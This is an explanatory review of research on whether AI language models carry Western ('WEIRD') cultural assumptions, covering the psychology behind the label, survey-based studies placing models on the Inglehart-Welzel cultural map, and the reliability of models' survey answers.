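# WEIRD Training Data, Western Assumptions in AI Models, and Models Built to Predict Other Cultures' Preferences

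## What WEIRD means, and the claim and remedy at issue

A language model learns to predict text and, after further training, can answer questions as an assistant. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best-known example. People in most countries now use such assistants for facts, advice and help with writing. Critics argue that the text these models learn from, and the people who rate their answers during training, come disproportionately from rich Western countries, so the models carry Western assumptions to users who do not share them. The critics often call the models "WEIRD", a term from psychology that stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. One proposed remedy is to build models that predict what people in a particular country, audience or customer group would prefer.

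### Where the label comes from

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, introduced the label WEIRD to criticise their own field, the behavioural sciences. Researchers wrote about "people" and "humans" based on experiments with a very narrow set of them. In leading journals from six branches of psychology between 2003 and 2007, 68% of subjects came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which hold about 12% of the world's population. Two-thirds of the American samples in the main journal of social psychology consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the United States, Canada and a few Western European countries still supply over 90% of experimental participants.

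This matters because, in many of the comparative studies Henrich and colleagues reviewed, results differed a good deal from place to place, and WEIRD subjects were often at one end of the range. People everywhere are roughly alike in some ways, such as in recognising basic facial expressions, and Henrich and colleagues expected the full list of similarities to be long.

Their best-documented case is probably the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of real money with a stranger, and if the stranger refuses, neither gets anything. Players in industrialised countries, mostly students, typically offer 40% to 50% and often refuse offers below about 30%. Some theorists took this as evidence that all humans had evolved a sense of fairness. Two linked projects then ran this and similar games in 23 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. In some of the smallest,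 people made low offers and nobody refused them. In a variant where the second player cannot refuse, American adults gave nearly twice as much as the Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, or the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. In almost half of the societies, some players refused offers for being too generous, which undergraduates do not do.

How people describe themselves also varies. When psychologists ask people to write statements about who they are, Australians, Americans and Swedes tend to mention traits and attitudes, while Malaysians, East Asians and the Maasai of East Africa more often mention roles and relationships. A pooled analysis of experiments in 17 societies found that people in the West are less likely than people elsewhere to agree with a majority that is plainly wrong.

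The most famous example, the Müller-Lyer illusion, is also the shakiest. In this illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Fieldwork from the 1960s suggested that American students see the effect strongly and San foragers in the Kalahari not at all, supposedly because the San grew up without carpentered corners. *Is visual perception WEIRD?* (Amir and Firestone, 2025) calls this cultural explanation almost certainly false. Animals show the illusion, it occurs in senses other than vision, and people born blind experience it once surgeons restore their sight. The old field data also conflict, since a 1905 study found two groups in the forests of southern India *more* susceptible than the English. Other researchers still report large cultural differences in how people see illusions. This dispute hardly affects the argument about AI, because Amir and Firestone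 also call it indisputable that culture shapes politics, food choices and religious commitments, which are much closer to what people worry about in a chatbot.

Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggested that results in economic games may vary because players interpret the situation differently, not necessarily because their psychology is deeply different. For example, a player who thinks the experimenter's money is a gift that creates obligations is in effect playing a different game. The same doubt applies to any questionnaire written for one culture and used in another, or written for people and given to a machine.

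### Does the label split the world in two?

The main criticism of the label is that it sorts humanity into two groups. Ghai (2021), in *It's time to reimagine sample diversity and retire the WEIRD dichotomy*, argues that the world's population does not divide neatly this way, and that "non-WEIRD" does not adequately describe the lives of the people it groups together. According to an article from the Association for Psychological Science, studies comparing a WEIRD sample with a non-WEIRD one also tend to neglect differences within each country, and so can give a misleading picture of culture.

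The label's defenders reply that they never meant a dichotomy. *Beyond WEIRD* (Apicella, Norenzayan and Henrich, 2020) describes the label as a consciousness-raising device rather than a theory, and points out that the original article has whole sections on variation among Western countries and within the United States. The encyclopedia entry repeats a comparison by the people who coined the term, who say that dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD is like discovering penguins and then classifying all other creatures, including cobras and octopuses, as "non-penguins".

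That defence is right about the 2010 article, in which Henrich and colleagues warned against treating their comparisons as a single scale. But they do not control how others use the label, and the encyclopedia entry concedes that researchers have spent considerable time debating which countries count as WEIRD. Good data also support the critics' point about variation within countries. Apicella and colleagues themselves discuss by far the largest study of economic preferences, which measured patience, trust, altruism and attitudes to risk in 80,000 people across 76 countries and found substantial variation both between and within countries.

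The claim that a model is WEIRD would be more precise if it specified whose answers the model's answers resemble, on which questions, and by how much. Some AI researchers have related reservations about the term. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025) use it in the title of *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, but explain in a footnote that they do not fully adopt it because the gaps in AI's coverage do not exactly match the acronym's five categories.

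### How Western assumptions could get into a model

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each round of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a survey question, it may well produce more survey questions instead of an answer.

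Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then have people or other AI systems rate its attempts, and adjust it towards what scores well. They may also reward it automatically, for instance when its code runs. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the international scientific report of that name, developers increasingly rely on post-training to improve capability.

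Western assumptions could enter a model during pretraining or post-training. Mihalcea and colleagues call a slant that comes from the pretraining text "knowledge bias" and the preferences that post-training adds "alignment bias." The difference matters in practice because more text from Kenya might do little to change a preference introduced by Californian raters.

The argument is a chain of four claims, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) sets out much of the argument and reports that an OpenAI model answered value surveys most like people in Western countries.

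1. **The text and the ratings come mostly from WEIRD people.** To show this, researchers have to count sources and raters. Atari and colleagues cite a United Nations estimate that about 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023, and people who are not online write very little of the web. On raters, Mihalcea and colleagues cite a 2018 study of Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where 75% of the workers were in the United States and 16% in India. That is suggestive, but it is old, and it describes a marketplace and not the staff who rate any current model.
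2. **Models learn the values that this material carries.** Here the evidence has to come from training itself, for example by testing one model before and after a stage, or by training similar models on different text. Text can describe a value without endorsing it, and a large enough collection describes nearly all of them. Atari and colleagues call the training data the "most likely" cause of what they found. They did not test it.
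3. **The values show in answers.** Questionnaires can reveal part of this, and ordinary requests another part. A model that picks the secular option on a survey might still give a devout user perfectly suitable advice, so results from one setting do not settle the other.
4. **Users elsewhere are served worse, or nudged towards Western views.** This is a claim about people, and only studies of users can establish it. Mihalcea and colleagues offer an invented case: an 11-year-old boy in Romania asks for male role models, and the assistant suggests the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu. It conveys what the harm would look like, though not how often it happens, and the fault in it looks more like ignorance of Romania than like a Western value.

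Each claim needs its own evidence. Even if a count proved that Americans wrote nine-tenths of a model's training text, we would still need to test whether the model favours American views when a student in Jakarta asks about moving out of the family home.

### The human yardstick

To decide whose values a model's answers resemble, researchers need a record of what people in many countries think. Most use the World Values Survey, an international research programme that has asked people about family, religion, politics, work and trust since 1981. It covers over 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Teams repeat the survey in waves. The seventh ran from 2017 to early 2022, and Atari and colleagues had usable data from 94,278 of its respondents in 65 nations. The eighth began in January 2024, with fieldwork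 planned through 2026.

Each country has its own team, which translates a common questionnaire and interviews adults, mostly face to face in their homes. The fifth wave's sampling rules, in the IHSN survey catalogue, required at least 1,200 completed interviews in most countries and samples that represented everyone aged 18 or over in private households, whatever their citizenship or language. The organisers prefer full probability samples, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, but these can be very expensive, according to general guidelines in the same catalogue.

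In Mexico, for example, the team for the seventh wave selected 496 local voting districts across all 32 states from the electoral authority's list of 68,364, according to the World Values Survey Association's *World Values Survey Wave 7 in México*. The team interviewed 1,741 adults in those districts in the first months of 2018.

Even careful samples come out lopsided. WVS Indonesia's *The World Values Survey* lists 2,306 eighth-wave respondents, of whom 1,370 are women and 928 are men, in a country where the sexes are about equal in number. Analysts correct for this with weights. To give the two groups equal influence, they would count each woman as roughly 0.84 of a person and each man as 1.24. Weights cannot correct every problem. In some countries, people may be reluctant to tell a stranger at the door what they think of religion or the government.

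### Expressing, adapting and predicting

Discussions of "culturally aligned" AI often fail to distinguish between three things a model can do. The question of whether grown children have a duty to look after their parents at home illustrates the difference.

A model *expresses* a value when someone asks for its own view on whether adult children have a duty to care for their parents, and it answers that they do or that it depends on what everyone wants. It *adapts* when a woman in Lagos asks how to arrange care for her father and its advice takes account of her family, her budget and what she considers decent. It *predicts* when it estimates what share of Nigerian adults would say that such a duty exists.

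Only prediction has a straightforward right answer, which a good survey can supply. Adapting succeeds if the advice suits this particular woman, who may disagree with most of her compatriots. When a model speaks in its own voice, it is not obvious that it should match any country. A model can also have one of these abilities without another. For example, it might sound thoroughly Californian in its own voice and still forecast Nigerian opinion well.

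As a remedy, researchers train models to predict how a population will answer questions. Companies sell simulated customers on the same principle. If these models work, they give governments and firms a useful forecasting tool. But the assistant that the woman in Lagos talks to may not change unless somebody uses the forecasts to shape its advice, and even then, it isn't clear whether average opinion should influence what she hears.

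Researchers can use a model to predict a group's preferences in two ways. They can ask it to answer many times as if it were various members of the group, then tally the answers. Or they can ask it directly for the percentages, a method that *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) calls estimation. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a mismatch between the two methods in post-trained assistants. A model may be able to state a 60/40 split but fail to produce one over 200 separate answers.

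### Scoring a prediction

The thing to predict is a response distribution, meaning the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) gives the usual definition for survey data. If respondent *i* has weight *wᵢ* and gives answer *xᵢ*, the share choosing answer *r* is

$$P(r) = \frac{\sum_i w_i \,\mathbf{1}\{x_i = r\}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the respondent chose *r* and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds the weights of everyone who chose *r* and divides by the total weight. For a model that answers many times, the share is the unweighted proportion of its answers that are *r*.

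Total variation distance then measures how far the model's distribution *Q* lies from the population's distribution *P*:

$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_r |P(r) - Q(r)|$$

If a country splits 60/40 on a yes/no question and the model predicts 75/25, the two gaps are 0.15 each, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.15. This means 15% of the population would have to switch answers to match the prediction. The distance ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no answer in common.

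The measure does not account for the order of the answers. On a scale from "very important" to "not at all important", a model receives the same penalty whether it misplaces a tenth of the population by one step or by the full length of the scale. *Emulate or Estimate?* therefore also reports the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes bigger misses more.

The survey's own figure is uncertain too. With 1,200 respondents picked purely at random, a result of 60% has a margin of error of nearly three percentage points, so a distance of 0.02 on one yes/no question may be only noise. A useful baseline is a program that has no information about the country and answers 50/50 to every yes/no question. In the example above, it would be 0.10 away, closer than the model that predicted 75/25.

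## Giving models the value surveys written for people

Much of the later talk of WEIRD models goes back to 2023, when Atari and colleagues put the World Values Survey to a model.

### A sixty-sixth country

Atari and colleagues treated an OpenAI model, which they call GPT, as if it were one more country in the survey's seventh wave. They asked it each question 1,000 times, which is close to the number of people a national team interviews. Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a question produces a spread of answers. After cleaning the data, they had 262 variables on subjects from religion and family to migration and corruption.

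They then put all the variables on a common scale and ran a cluster analysis, which groups the countries whose answers are most alike. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest. The press article *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* (MacAndrew, 2026) names Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as the closest, leaving out the United States and Uruguay, which top the preprint's list.

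GPT's answers were closest to those from the United States, but they were not those of a typical American. Atari and colleagues also condensed the 262 variables into fewer underlying dimensions. GPT again fell among the WEIRD countries on the two dimensions that capture the most variation, but it was an outlier from every human population on the next two. It resembled WEIRD countries particularly closely on political attitudes.

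### Where the figure of −.70 comes from

The best-known number in the preprint is a correlation of −.70 between a country's cultural distance from the United States and GPT's similarity to its people. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and this one is a correlation of correlations, which takes a few steps to compute:

1. Take one country, say Pakistan, and list its average answer on every variable. Make the same list for GPT.
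2. Correlate the two lists. The result is high if GPT scores high where Pakistanis score high and low where they score low.
3. Do the same for the other countries, which gives one similarity figure for each of the 65.
4. Look up each country's cultural distance from the United States, on a scale that Michael Muthukrishna and other psychologists published in 2020. It covered 49 of the 65.
5. Correlate the similarity figures with the distances across those 49 countries.

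In symbols, if *g* is GPT's average answer to question *q*, *h* is the average answer in country *c*, and *d* is that country's distance from the United States, then

$$s_c = \operatorname{corr}_q\,(g_q,\; h_{c,q}), \qquad r = \operatorname{corr}_c\,(s_c,\; d_c) = -0.70$$

The negative correlation means that GPT's answers resemble a population's answers less the further that population is from the United States. Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, so distance accounts for about half of the variation between countries in how similar their answers are to GPT's. The result barely changed when Atari and colleagues used only the rank order of the countries (−.72), and it held in a model that allowed for similarities between neighbouring countries.

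This number measures how closely the countries follow the trend, but not how large the differences between them are. If GPT's answers correlated at .80 with American answers and at .70 with Pakistani ones, with every other country in between, the final figure could still be −.70, even though GPT would follow Pakistani opinion nearly as well as American opinion. The second step also doesn't account for the overall level of the ratings. If GPT rated everything exactly one point higher than Pakistanis do, its correlation with Pakistan would be perfect.

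The correlation is also somewhat circular, because Muthukrishna's group built the distance scale from earlier waves of the same survey. A model that answers like an American will almost inevitably look less like a country whose answers are far from American ones. The correlation is therefore good evidence that GPT's answers leaned American, but little evidence of why they did.

### Culture, money or internet access

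Atari and colleagues then repeated the comparison using national statistics instead of cultural distance. GPT's similarity to a country's population correlated at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. It also correlated at .85 with the logarithm of GDP per person and at .69 with the share of people who use the internet.

They had predicted this pattern, since WEIRD countries are rich and connected, but it makes the cause harder to isolate. National wealth predicts GPT's similarity at least as well as cultural distance does, and rich countries also tend to have more schooling, more people online and freer politics. They probably write more of the web per person, and AI companies may find it easier to recruit raters there. Because all these things rise together across a few dozen countries, a correlation cannot show which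 of them matters.

In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tried to examine each letter of WEIRD separately. They gave 47 questions about social values to GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, and compared its response distributions with those of 64 countries and territories. They scored each country separately on five measures: whether the political scientist Samuel Huntington classed it as part of Western civilisation, average years of schooling, industrial competitiveness, income per person and political rights.

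Each of the five scores, taken alone, was associated with a closer match to the model. When Qi and colleagues put all five in one regression, controlling each for the others, only income and being Western remained statistically significant, and being Western barely did. Income also had the larger coefficient. The model matched East Asia and Russia relatively well too, which a purely Western bias would not explain. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) points out that Japan, South Korea and Chile meet the acronym's other criteria without being Western.

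Qi and colleagues also tested why wealth might matter. Internet use did not account for the link, which counts against the explanation that a larger share of people in rich countries are online and leave text behind. A rating of internet freedom, which covers censorship and obstacles to access, accounted for part of it. This may be because censored text conceals what people think, or because companies recruit their raters in freer countries. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot settle this without knowing more about how the model was trained.

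### Shampoo, hair and beard

Atari and colleagues also gave GPT two tasks from cultural psychology. In one, the triad task, people see three words and pick the two that are most closely related. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Psychologists call pairing by category analytic and pairing by relationship holistic. WEIRD people pair by category more often than others do.

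GPT answered 20 such triads 1,100 times. Its score was closer to those of the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland than to those of the other 27 human populations compared. All but one of the 31 populations took the test on a website, so they were not national samples like the World Values Survey's. Researchers individually interviewed the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina.

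The other task was a version of the "I am" test, in which people describe themselves. Westerners tend to list traits, while others tend to list roles and relationships. Atari and colleagues again asked GPT 1,100 times, this time to list ten ways an average person might identify themselves. It mostly listed personal characteristics, which put its "average person" at the WEIRD end of the human range.

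This result is weaker than it may seem. A human participant describes one person, whereas GPT had to suggest ten options for a stranger, in English, and family roles may be less useful for that. The task does test how the model represents people in general, and the same issue comes up in the best-known follow-up.

### The cultural map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the World Values Survey into a two-axis chart now called the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map. Ten survey questions determine a country's position. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" values on the left to "self-expression" values on the right. According to the list of questions in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026), people at the survival end put security first, describe themselves as not very happy, are wary of trusting others, would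 not sign a petition and think homosexuality is never justifiable. The vertical axis runs from "traditional" to "secular-rational" values. People at the traditional end consider God very important, value obedience and faith in a child more than independence, and think abortion is never justifiable. The other two questions are about national pride and respect for authority.

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) recommends reading the map as a set of relationships, not as a ranking. Countries that are close together have similar values.

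Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five GPT models on this map. They later extended the study to newer models and published it in the journal PNAS Nexus in 2024. They started from 393,536 survey responses and standardised the answers to each question, so that zero is the average answer and one unit is one standard deviation. A principal component analysis then found the two weighted sums of the ten answers that keep as much of the variation between people as two numbers can. The usual rescaling turns those sums into map coordinates:

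$$x = 1.81 \times PC_1 + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61 \times PC_2 - 0.01$$

A respondent who is average on every question scores zero on both components, so their position is (0.38, −0.01). A country's position is the mean position of its respondents. Tao and colleagues placed a model by applying the same weights to its ten answers, then measured its straight-line distance to each of 107 countries and territories. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the answers, so those close together on the map can still differ considerably in their answers.

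Each model was told that it was "an average human being" responding to a survey, then retested with nine rewordings, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen". The table gives results for four of the models, averaged over those wordings.

| Model | Nearest countries (distance) | Farthest country (distance) | Average distance to all countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 |
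| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86), Iceland (0.97) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21), Switzerland (0.28) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 |
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20), Andorra (0.21) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 |

The fifth and oldest model, GPT-3 from 2020, had an average distance of 2.39, though it was tested on a single wording. Four years of development had not brought OpenAI's models any closer to the average country. All five leaned towards self-expression, while their positions on the vertical axis varied with no trend over time. Tao and colleagues mention the English prompts, the mix of training text and the values of an American development team as possible causes, but did not test them against each other. They also tried naming a country in the prompt, which brought many answers closer to that country's but made some worse.

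If a model is asked to answer as an average human being, the literally correct answer is that of the survey's average respondent, who sits at about (0.38, −0.01) on the map. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) reports that the GPT models' average position was (3.35, 0.50), about three units away. The models may hold Western values, or they may be factually mistaken about what the average human thinks, and their position on the map doesn't show which.

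Some of the ten questions are also poorly suited to a chatbot. A person who says they are happy and that most people can be trusted scores higher on self-expression. A chatbot trained to be pleasant may give the same answers without reflecting Finnish values. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of this. The study asked ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions. When asked in English, the model gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs, whereas people's answers vary in every country.

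### Asking without a persona, and in other languages

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, put survey questions to a model without asking it to answer as any particular person. Their paper, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions. Most came from the Pew Research Center's international polls, and 353 came from the World Values Survey. The researchers compared the probability that the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen it.

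The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, so the Western lean does not depend on the "average human" wording. But here too, the model's answers could differ considerably from those of the people they most resembled. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of about 1%. In the polls, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

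Durmus and colleagues then asked the same questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish, using the model's own translations, which native speakers checked. The answers to the Russian questions were still closer to American, Canadian and some European opinion than to Russian opinion. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models with the World Values Survey in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and also concluded that a model can be good at a language without matching its speakers' values.

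Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Nature Human Behaviour), found that the language of the prompt does affect a model's answers. They ran each measure 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese on a version of GPT-4 and on Baidu's ERNIE 3.5. Some measures concern how far a person sees themselves as part of a group. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and picked pairs of circles to represent a person and their relatives or colleagues. In Chinese, both models agreed more with the group-minded statements and chose circles that overlapped more.

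Other measures concern styles of thinking. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of a syllogism which concludes that cigarettes are healthy because they are made of plants and everything made of plants is healthy. The models were more likely to accept that the conclusion follows when tested in English, and more likely to reject it as absurd when tested in Chinese. In Chinese they also attributed a person's behaviour more to the situation and less to character, and gave higher odds that two fighting kindergarteners would one day become lovers. These differences all run in the same direction as those psychologists have reported between Chinese and American people, and Lu and Zhang described them as medium to large.

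The differences also appeared in GPT's advice to an insurer choosing between a slogan about "your future, your peace of mind" and one about "your family's future, your promise". GPT favoured the individual slogan in English and the family one in Chinese.

This result and that of Durmus and colleagues can both be true. Durmus and colleagues measured which country's answers the model's were closest to, while Lu and colleagues measured whether the model's answers change with the language. Suppose Americans score 20 on a scale of group-mindedness and Chinese people score 70, and a model scores 20 in English and 30 in Chinese. Switching to Chinese moves the model's score towards the Chinese one, but it is still much closer to the American one. Different models and questions may also explain some of the difference between the two results.

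### Which results hold on newer models

The Western lean on the cultural map is the most often repeated of these findings. Nguyen and Ahmad put the ten questions to twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, and published the results in August 2026. They could place ten of the models on the map, but not Meta's Llama 3.1 8B or the Arabic-focused AceGPT, because these two refused some of the questions. Llama, for example, refused the questions on whether homosexuality and abortion can be justified.

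| Model | Developer's country | Survival to self-expression (*x*) | Traditional to secular (*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
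| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models, including the four Chinese ones, are on the self-expression side. Their vertical positions vary widely. The smallest and largest of the three Qwen models, from the same company and generation, are 4.4 units apart, more than the distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Jordan. Changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model by up to 2.4 units, so single coordinates are unreliable, but the table does support the overall lean toward self-expression.

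Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the only one of the twelve from 2026, and most of the others are small models from 2023 or 2024. Claude is less than one unit to the right of the average country, while GPT-4o is more than three. One model can't establish a trend, but if other recent models have positions similar to Claude's, the claim that chatbots answer like Scandinavians will need revising.

Other repeats have found similar results. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces Tao's procedure on five models that anyone can download, and concludes that the findings extend beyond OpenAI's products. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), answers given as a "typical person" land in the map's Catholic European zone, a different part of the West. Atari told MacAndrew that his team had rerun its analysis with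 newer models, and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results were largely unchanged, though the interview includes no model names or figures. His group has since turned from models' own answers to their estimates of other people's moral concerns. It found that models overestimate these concerns in Western populations and underestimate them in non-Western ones, according to Dolan (2026), in *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass*.

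The triad result has held up less well. Hu and colleagues ran a similar task on GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, 100 times for each model in each language. GPT-4o paired words by relationship more often than the Chinese model did, the reverse of the difference between Americans and East Asians. ERNIE did so less often in Chinese than in English, which is also the reverse of what the human results would predict. Because the human benchmark came from earlier studies, the scores do not show whether GPT-4o is still close to the Dutch and the Finns. But they make it hard to believe that how a model pairs words reveals a national style of thought.

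Evidence on the language effect is mixed. When models explained a worker's lateness, Hu and colleagues found an effect in the same direction as Lu's team, but it was small, with average ratings for collective causes of 3.05 in Chinese and 2.93 in English on a seven-point scale. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, attempted a broader replication on eight models current in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 and ERNIE 4.5. They used 30 to 60 items per experiment, while Lu and colleagues had mostly used 4 to 12. Language had no overall effect in any of the four main experiments, although a few models showed one on particular tasks. In an additional test with the overlapping circles, only ERNIE responded differently in the two languages.

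Sun and Wang conclude that the original effects were artefacts of particular models and tasks. Nature Human Behaviour declined to publish their comment, saying that it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions. The replication has weaknesses. Sun and Wang wrote new test items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they made the models give reasons for each answer. In the experiment on explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both the English and Chinese prompts. That instruction alone could remove a difference between languages, since Lu and colleagues had found that a similar line in an English prompt produced answers much like the answers to Chinese prompts.

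But that objection applies to only one of the four experiments, and the other three also found no overall effect. Lu and colleagues probably did find a real difference in the two models they tested, but as of 2026 the evidence doesn't show that asking a model in Chinese reliably produces a more culturally Chinese answer.

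## How reliable a model's survey answers are

A model's survey answer can change for reasons unrelated to values. A model may answer the same question with a 7 on one run and a 9 on the next, and a small change to the instructions can also shift its answer. Nguyen and Ahmad measured both effects in the twelve models they tried to place on the cultural map, and compared these effects with the differences between the models.

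### Comparing noise with signal

They asked each of the map's ten questions in 30 wordings, which combined ten descriptions of the respondent, like those in Tao and colleagues' study, with three tones. The neutral wordings had no added phrases, the friendly ones included phrases like "we'd love to hear what you think", and the combative ones included a demand for a direct answer. They also ran one neutral wording ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Their map uses the 88 countries with complete data on all ten questions.

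For each model *m* and question *q*, they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{wording}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{models}}(q)}$$

Each σ is a standard deviation, which measures how widely numbers spread around their average. The first covers the ten repeats, the second the 30 wordings, and the third the twelve models' average answers to the question. If the ratio is above 1, a single answer is not enough to reliably distinguish the model from the average model.

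For example, models rated how justifiable abortion is on a scale from 1 to 10. The answers of Yi-6B, a Chinese model, had a standard deviation of 1.48 across repeats of the question and 1.37 across different wordings. The standard deviation between the models' average answers was 1.46, so Yi-6B's ratio is (1.48 + 1.37) / 1.46, or 1.95. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer every time, so its ratio is 0.

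The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 model-question pairs with enough answers to calculate it, and exceeded 2 in 14. Yi-6B's ratio was above 1 on nine of ten questions, and Qwen2.5-3B's on none. Bigger models were not always steadier, as GPT-4o's ratio was above 1 on six questions and GPT-4o-mini's on two. Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that larger models may phrase their answers in more varied ways, which the study's software could wrongly count as different answers, but they have no direct evidence for this.

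The count of 49 depends on some debatable choices. Adding the two standard deviations gives an upper limit on the noise. The usual formula for independent errors, the square root of the sum of their squares, would lower Phi3-Mini's ratio on homosexuality from 1.35 to 0.95. Claude Sonnet 4.6's published ratios may be too low, because its repeats were identical by design. With only twelve models, the denominator is uncertain by about a fifth. The highest ratio, 5.56 for AceGPT on abortion, comes from just five repeats and nine wordings, because the model gave no usable answer to the rest.

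Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, about GPT-4o's average distance from a country in Tao and colleagues' study, but never moved Qwen2.5-3B by more than 0.11. A result such as "closest to Finland" may therefore reflect the tone if only one was tested.

### Is the Western lean only noise?

The denominator of these ratios is the spread between models, so a high ratio means that the models are hard to tell apart. That can happen because they all lean the same way, so a high ratio does not show that the Western lean is noise as well.

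Suppose people in the average country rate the justifiability of divorce at 4 out of 10, and twelve models have averages between 8.5 and 9.5. The standard deviation between the models might be 0.3. If each model's answers vary by 0.6, the ratio is 2, which fails the test badly. Yet every model's average is at least 4.5 points above the human average, many times the variation in its own answers.

The ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map all fell in the self-expression half, with an average horizontal position of 2.97, against 0.38 for the average country. The friendly and combative tones tended to push models further towards self-expression, so the neutral tone did not create the lean. A few models, such as Gemma2-2B at 0.88, are close enough to the average country that a different prompt might change the conclusion about them individually.

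Even a consistent lean in a model's answers could be an artefact of the questionnaire. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave an American census survey to 43 models and found that they favoured certain options because of their position or label, such as the letter A. When the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers moved towards an even split between them. The models then seemed to resemble whichever groups of people had the most evenly spread answers.

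Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, tested four families of open models and calculated how often a model gave its most common answer across different versions of a question. The average was 91% when they paraphrased the instructions. When they reordered the options, it fell to 41% overall and 33% on questions about opinions and values. Nguyen and Ahmad never changed the order of the options, so their ratios for the cultural map probably leave out a large source of instability.

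Option order could also bias models' answers in one direction. On three of the questions behind the map's horizontal axis (happiness, trust and petitions), the self-expressive answer comes first, so a model that tended to pick the first option would look more Scandinavian than it should. Option order cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the homosexuality scale starts at "never justifiable", and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B chose 10, the other end, whenever they gave a usable answer.

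Consistent answers do not rule out such artefacts. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a personality test that includes statements with opposite meanings, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, but models that agreed more with one tended to agree more with the other too. This tendency to favour one end of the scale accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. It was weaker in more capable models but did not disappear.

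Meyer and colleagues studied personality and attitudes to risk, not cultural values. The habit also raised some models' scores and lowered others', so it explains false differences between models better than it explains a bias they all share.

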